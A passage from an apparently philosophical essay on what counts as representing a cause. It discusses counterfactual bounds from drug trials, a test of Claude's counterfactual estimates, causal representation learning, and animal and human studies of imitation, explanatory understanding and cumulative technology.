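The coins are an extreme case, because strong effects allow a much narrower range of answers. If a drug raises the recovery rate from 10% to 90%, at most 10% of patients would recover either way, so at least 89% of the treated patients who recovered needed the drug. Assuming that the drug never harms anyone reduces the range to a single value, because c must then be as large as possible. For the coins, that assumption implies model A, but no trial of the drug could confirm the assumption.

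With three treatments, even if we could know how many patients would recover under both treatments in every pair, we couldn't work out how many would recover under all three. Suppose each treatment cures half of all patients, and for any two treatments, a quarter of patients would recover under both. The share who would recover under all three could still be zero or a quarter.

### What a system represents when both models fit

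Suppose a machine predicts Y and chooses X as well as anyone could. On the functional account, it's not obvious which of the two models it represents.

A defender can say that the machine's content is indeterminate. It represents what the two models share, namely that setting X doesn't change how often Y is 1, and nothing that would decide between them. That seems right for a machine that only predicts and chooses, and the omission is no more a defect than a street map's omission of building heights. But omitting what distinguishes the models is different from representing that either could be true. If someone asks how likely Y was to have been different, a machine that answers "anywhere from 0% to 100%" is correct about what the evidence leaves open, while a machine that can't represent the question is neither correct nor mistaken about it.

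A bolder reply is that A and B don't differ. Rovai mentions that the statistician Philip Dawid doubts whether it means anything to ask how one patient's outcomes with and without treatment are related. If the question is meaningless, A and B are two ways of writing the same model.

The strength of this reply depends on what U is. If U is a gene, researchers who discover it can run the trial separately for patients with each version. The drug will do nothing in either group if model A is true, but it will save everybody in one group and kill everybody in the other if model B is true. It's hard to believe that discovering the gene created this difference between the models. But if U is just a name for chance, and nothing about the patient fixes it in advance, there is nothing to discover and Dawid's doubt is much more persuasive. The machine behaves the same way in both cases, so we can't tell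 from its behaviour whether the difference between the models is empty.

The defender can also count more uses of the model. Suppose a hospital has to compensate the family of every patient whom the drug killed. The hospital owes nothing under model A, but under model B it owes money to the family of every patient who took the drug and died. A machine that handled these claims would act differently, and explain the deaths differently, depending on which model it contained. The complete description that the functional account relies on includes such uses, so the defender can attribute model A to one machine and model B to another.

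Nothing that happens later could show that a payment was a mistake. The two models are equally good by Woodward's standard, which is success at manipulation and control. Healey ties content to the reliability of inferences, but nobody can measure the reliability of an inference whose conclusion is never checked. So a defender who says the machine has a definite model has to let a use determine content even though nothing that happens later rewards or corrects that use. This position is coherent, and people often blame one another on the basis of such claims. But it departs from the idea that we should judge causal thinking by its usefulness, which was a large part of the account's appeal.

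Rival accounts have the same difficulty. Suppose the machine has an internal link from its state for X to its state for Y, as in model B. If an engineer cut the link, turning model B into model A, the machine would predict and choose exactly as well as before. By Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's test, it therefore wasn't exploiting any match between the link and the world. The machine's training history doesn't favour model B either, because the machine would have earned the same rewards without the link. Training could favour one model only if someone rewarded correct counterfactual answers. Miller and colleagues could do that because they had written the equations themselves, but nobody can do it for real patients.

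### The test on 300 causal models

When experiments don't settle a counterfactual question, the right answer is a range. Rovai tested whether predictors give one. In the first example, 50% of untreated patients and 70% of treated patients recover. Of the treated patients who recovered, the fraction who would not have recovered without the drug could be anywhere from 29% to 71%. Rovai gave Anthropic's Claude all the observational and experimental results, asked for this fraction five times, and got 40% each time.

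That answer is possible, but nothing in the data favours it over 35% or 60%. Rovai describes it as the result of assuming that a patient's two outcomes are independent, but that assumption gives 50%. If the drug never harms anyone, 40% of the untreated patients who didn't recover would have recovered with it. Claude may have confused that figure with the one it was asked for.

Rovai then drew 300 causal models at random and asked the same question about each.

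| Method | Average distance from the truth | Answers outside the possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.23 | 28% |
| Assuming that the two outcomes are independent | 0.18 | None |

A third method, which calculated the whole range, included the true value every time. This was expected, because the range by definition contains every value compatible with the data. The average distances are also a poor measure of reasoning, since even a perfect reasoner who had to give one number would usually miss. The 28% figure does show a failure of reasoning. In the first example, a predictor that subtracted 50% from 70% would answer 20%, which the trial had already ruled out.

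According to Rovai, the predictors did well on questions whose answers could be determined from the data. Rovai concludes that prediction "cannot represent uncertainty over counterfactual couplings", meaning uncertainty about how outcomes in different courses of events go together. That conclusion is too strong, because the test covered only one language model and scored single-number answers. The formula for the range is short, and a network can learn to output two numbers as easily as one. But no amount of data about X and Y can give a network a good reason to choose a particular number in the range.

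Some open questions concern the direction of an effect. To separate the contraceptive pill's direct effect on blood clots from its effect through preventing pregnancies, one can ask how the pill would change a woman's risk if she became pregnant exactly when she would have without it. This combines what happens with and without the pill, so no experiment observes it. In one of Rovai's models with this structure, the results of every possible experiment were compatible with a direct effect anywhere from −0.38 to +0.19, so the effect could have been harmful or helpful. Across another 300 random models, assuming independence gave the direct effect the wrong sign 27% of the time. Rovai didn't give Claude these 300 models.

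### Recovering hidden variables

If U is a gene, finding it would show whether model A or model B is true. Learning systems often have to find variables like this themselves. A robot's camera supplies pixels, and the robot has to work out that the scene contains blocks with positions and speeds. Learning high-level causal variables from such low-level data is called causal representation learning, an aim that Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues set out in 2021.

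*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) explains that observations aren't enough to identify the hidden causes without further assumptions. Suppose each image shows a block on a table. Its distance across the table and its distance up the table are independent, and both follow the same bell curve. If we instead measure the block's position along the table's two diagonals, the two new quantities are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A learner that sees only the images has no reason to prefer either pair. The same problem arises with other variables, because we can convert them into independent variables that follow bell curves, rotate those, and convert them back.

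Interventions can help a learner choose between the two pairs of distances. If someone pushes the block straight across the table, only one of the original distances changes, but both diagonal distances change. A learner that knows that each action changes one variable at a time can therefore prefer the original pair. Existing methods differ in how much information about the actions they require. CITRIS learns from videos and is given the variable that somebody changed, while implicit latent causal models learn from pairs of images that show the effect of an intervention.

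Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, begin with labelled variables, so their system only has to learn how to read them from images and which of them cause which. One of their simulated scenes has a pusher, four dominoes, a bell and a light. In a controlled test with dominoes, the system found the whole causal graph after 1,800 extra records in which it had intervened to set a variable. With the same number of extra records without interventions, it couldn't determine the direction of six arrows, and doubling those records to 3,600 didn't change that. The system needed data from interventions, as the hierarchy theorem would lead one to expect.

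The researchers assume that the graph has no loops, that it includes every common cause of its variables, and that setting one variable doesn't disturb the mechanisms behind the others. Even so, the system got the graph entirely right in only two of eight settings, and it made nine errors in a scene with a spring.

Even a correct graph doesn't settle counterfactuals about a single case because, as Ding and colleagues point out, one image may not reveal the background terms. Their system generates a counterfactual image by following Pearl's three steps, with the background term set to the difference between a variable's actual and predicted values. For the coins, this procedure would predict ½ for Y whatever X was. If Y came out as 1, it would assign the remaining ½ to the background term, so Y would still have been 1 with a different X. The procedure would therefore give the same answer as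 model A without any evidence against model B.

These methods also require the causes to be present in the data, even if they are mixed together. The image contains the dominoes' positions, though a learner has to work out how to read them. But in the hospital's records, the few resistant patients without hypertension look like everyone else until the outcome is known, so no method could identify them beforehand.

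### When simplicity is enough

A preference for simple solutions can partly replace labels and interventions. Zhang and colleagues prove this for variables that take only the values +1 and −1. They measure a function's complexity by its degree. Any function of such variables is a sum of products, and its degree is the number of variables in the longest product. If we write the coins' 0 as +1 and their 1 as −1, model B becomes Y = X × U, so U = X × Y.

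Suppose model B is true, U is a gene, and a network that sees X and Y has to predict the results of blood tests that depend only on the gene. The network could calculate each result directly from X × Y, which has degree 2. It could also calculate X and U first, for a total degree of 1 + 2 = 3, and then get each result from U, which adds 1 per test. For one blood test, the total is 2 with the direct method and 4 with the method that uses the gene. For ten, the totals are 20 and 13. So a network that is biased toward the lower total will represent the gene only if enough of the network's tasks depend on it.

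The blood tests are new evidence about U, so simplicity alone doesn't determine the choice between models A and B. The network can answer through a variable that stands for the gene or compute every answer separately. Both methods give the same answers, and the preference for simplicity determines which one the network uses.

The main theorem assumes that the number of tasks grows without limit, and that tasks that are simple functions of the true hidden variables are somewhat more common than they would be if every possible task were equally likely. The solution with the lowest total degree then recovers every hidden variable, though it may list them in a different order or swap +1 and −1. If all tasks are equally likely, the true variables have no advantage, because any set of variables makes some tasks simple and others complicated. The theorem therefore relies on a fact about networks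 and also on a fact about the world, that most things worth predicting depend on the world's true variables in fairly simple ways.

Zhang and colleagues also show that the variables a network uses can affect how well it generalises. Suppose the training data include only cases in which few of the hidden variables are −1. For some tasks, every simplest solution that works directly from the input fits the training data perfectly but fails on the full range of cases, while a solution that uses the true variables makes no errors. A defender of the functional account can therefore point to a difference in behaviour, although it appears only outside the training data.

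The theorem's conditions are demanding, because the input has to determine the hidden variables completely and training has to find the simplest solution. What is simple for one network architecture may also be complicated for another, so a badly matched network can learn the wrong variables. In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed some of the basic functions inside a transformer so that it could represent squares more easily. The modified transformer and a standard one both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the modified one better predicted the paths of thrown and colliding objects at speeds and sizes not seen in training.

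Zhang and colleagues also assume no causal structure among the hidden variables, so their theorem can't determine the causal links between them, such as which of two lamps switches on the other.

### Boxes, zips and wheels

People and other animals often succeed with mechanisms they can't see. Psychologists have tried to measure how much causal knowledge this takes.

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees and children*, used a puzzle box with two holes. A demonstrator pushed a tool into a hole in the top, then opened a door at the front and used the tool to pull out a reward. The first step was useless because a barrier inside the box kept the tool from reaching the reward. One version of the box was opaque. The other was clear, so an observer could see the tool hit the barrier. Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and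 16 children aged three and four watched the demonstration and then tried the box themselves. The table gives the median share of their tool insertions that went into the top hole.

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

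The chimpanzees mostly dropped the useless step once they could see it was useless. In separate tests, they also usually chose a rake that would touch the food over one that wouldn't (80% correct), and a box without a barrier over one with a barrier (75% correct). The children kept copying the useless step, even though the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and had left the room. Horner and Whiten suggest that the children paid more attention to what the demonstrator did, and perhaps thought it was deliberate. They don't think the children lacked the causal knowledge, since other studies find that children of this age can tell which steps matter.

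So a child who copies every step may know that one of them is useless. A learner can also succeed without such knowledge, as the chimpanzees did when they saw the opaque box first. The chimpanzees that started with the clear box mostly left the top hole alone when they later faced the opaque one. They may have remembered the barrier that they could no longer see. But there were only six of them, and a habit of using the front hole, learned on the clear box, would produce the same behaviour.

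Adults' reports of what they understand are also unreliable. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the best-known experiment, by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower than they had at first. Participants overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

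Later work has replicated the effect but suggests other possible explanations for it. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, again found the effect for devices in studies with 607 people. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know things that they could easily look up. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people's ratings also fall after they explain something unrelated, so trying to explain may make them less confident in general instead of exposing a particular gap in their understanding.

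The most useful explanation here is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio works. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, found that people judged their understanding more accurately when they had to think about physical processes instead of use. People who overrate their knowledge of a zip are therefore partly right, since they do know what happens if they pull it.

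In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) concludes that ordinary people's knowledge of mechanisms is coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent. Keil adds that scientists may not be so different, and that science works anyway because they learn to use what others understand.

Technology can also improve without its makers understanding it much better. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues asked students in Lille to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a movable weight. Its speed depended only on how close the weights were to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass was at the start. The students were arranged in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and passed the last two designs, with their speeds, to the next student in the chain. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel would be faster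 in each of ten pairs.

The wheels' average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the last. The maximum possible was about 154. The average score for understanding went from 4.60 to 4.47 out of 10. In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory, but this didn't make the wheels improve faster. Most of the theories covered only one of the two factors or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because this partly correct causal model led them to try fewer kinds of wheel.

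Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, reproduced the main result with 90 people in Gothenburg. They also report that a team in Lyon used the same wheel and concluded that technical reasoning did matter. Högberg's team thinks the experiment measures what people do and can't show how they think. That seems fair, because the score tests only some of what a student might know. Olivier Morin, an outside researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, makes the related point that imperfect causal understanding isn't the same as none. The students didn't move the weights at random, and they avoided designs that were bad in both respects.

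The experiment does support a narrower claim. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a technology can improve over generations just by people selectively copying successful solutions. A good wheel at the end of a chain is therefore weak evidence that anyone in the chain knew why it was good.

### "This works" and "this worked"

The last student in a chain may know little more than that a certain wheel is fast, and a chimpanzee with an opaque box may know only that a certain routine produces food. It isn't obvious that either represents a cause.

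There's a good case that the claim "this routine works" expresses a causal model. It implies that carrying out the routine produces food that wouldn't otherwise have come, which is a claim about an intervention. This claim can be false even if food usually follows the routine. If a keeper started to deliver food at the same rate whatever the chimpanzee did, food would follow the routine as often as before, but the routine would no longer work. The model has just one arrow, from the routine to the food. Any causal model leaves out some intermediate steps, so the lack of detail doesn't disqualify it.

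The chimpanzee's state might not have this content, however. It could be an instruction, "do this", that past rewards have strengthened. An experimenter could tell an instruction from a claim by delivering the food whether or not the chimpanzee performs the routine, and seeing whether it stops. If it stops because the routine no longer makes a difference, then it was tracking more than a sequence of events. The same test applies to a network that recommends a drug. If patients begin to recover equally well without the drug, a network that represents the drug as working should stop recommending it, provided that it receives data on untreated patients.

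On the functional account, a bare "this works" can count as representing a cause, but with very little content. It supports a conclusion only about the whole routine, not about its parts. The chimpanzees that put the tool in both holes were right that the routine produced food, but they could not have inferred from "this works" that half of it was unnecessary. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the example of manioc, a root that people have prepared by traditional methods for generations without knowing what each step is for. These methods work well as long as nothing changes. If a material runs out or the method has to suit a new place, someone who knows why it works is much better able to adapt it. On Shea's stricter view, the chimpanzee's single link is probably too simple to be a structural representation, since there are no relations among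 several parts for the chimpanzee to use.

Knowing that something works in general is also different from knowing that it worked in a particular case. A trial in which recovery rises from 50% to 70% establishes that a drug works. But a patient who took it and recovered can't infer that the drug was responsible, because the chance of that could be anywhere from 29% to 71%, and adding patients to the trial wouldn't narrow the range. A chimpanzee with a clear box, by contrast, can see the tool hit the barrier, so it can tell that the first step made no difference on that attempt. The patient's doctors would have to find out what the drug did inside that patient's body to know as much about its effect.
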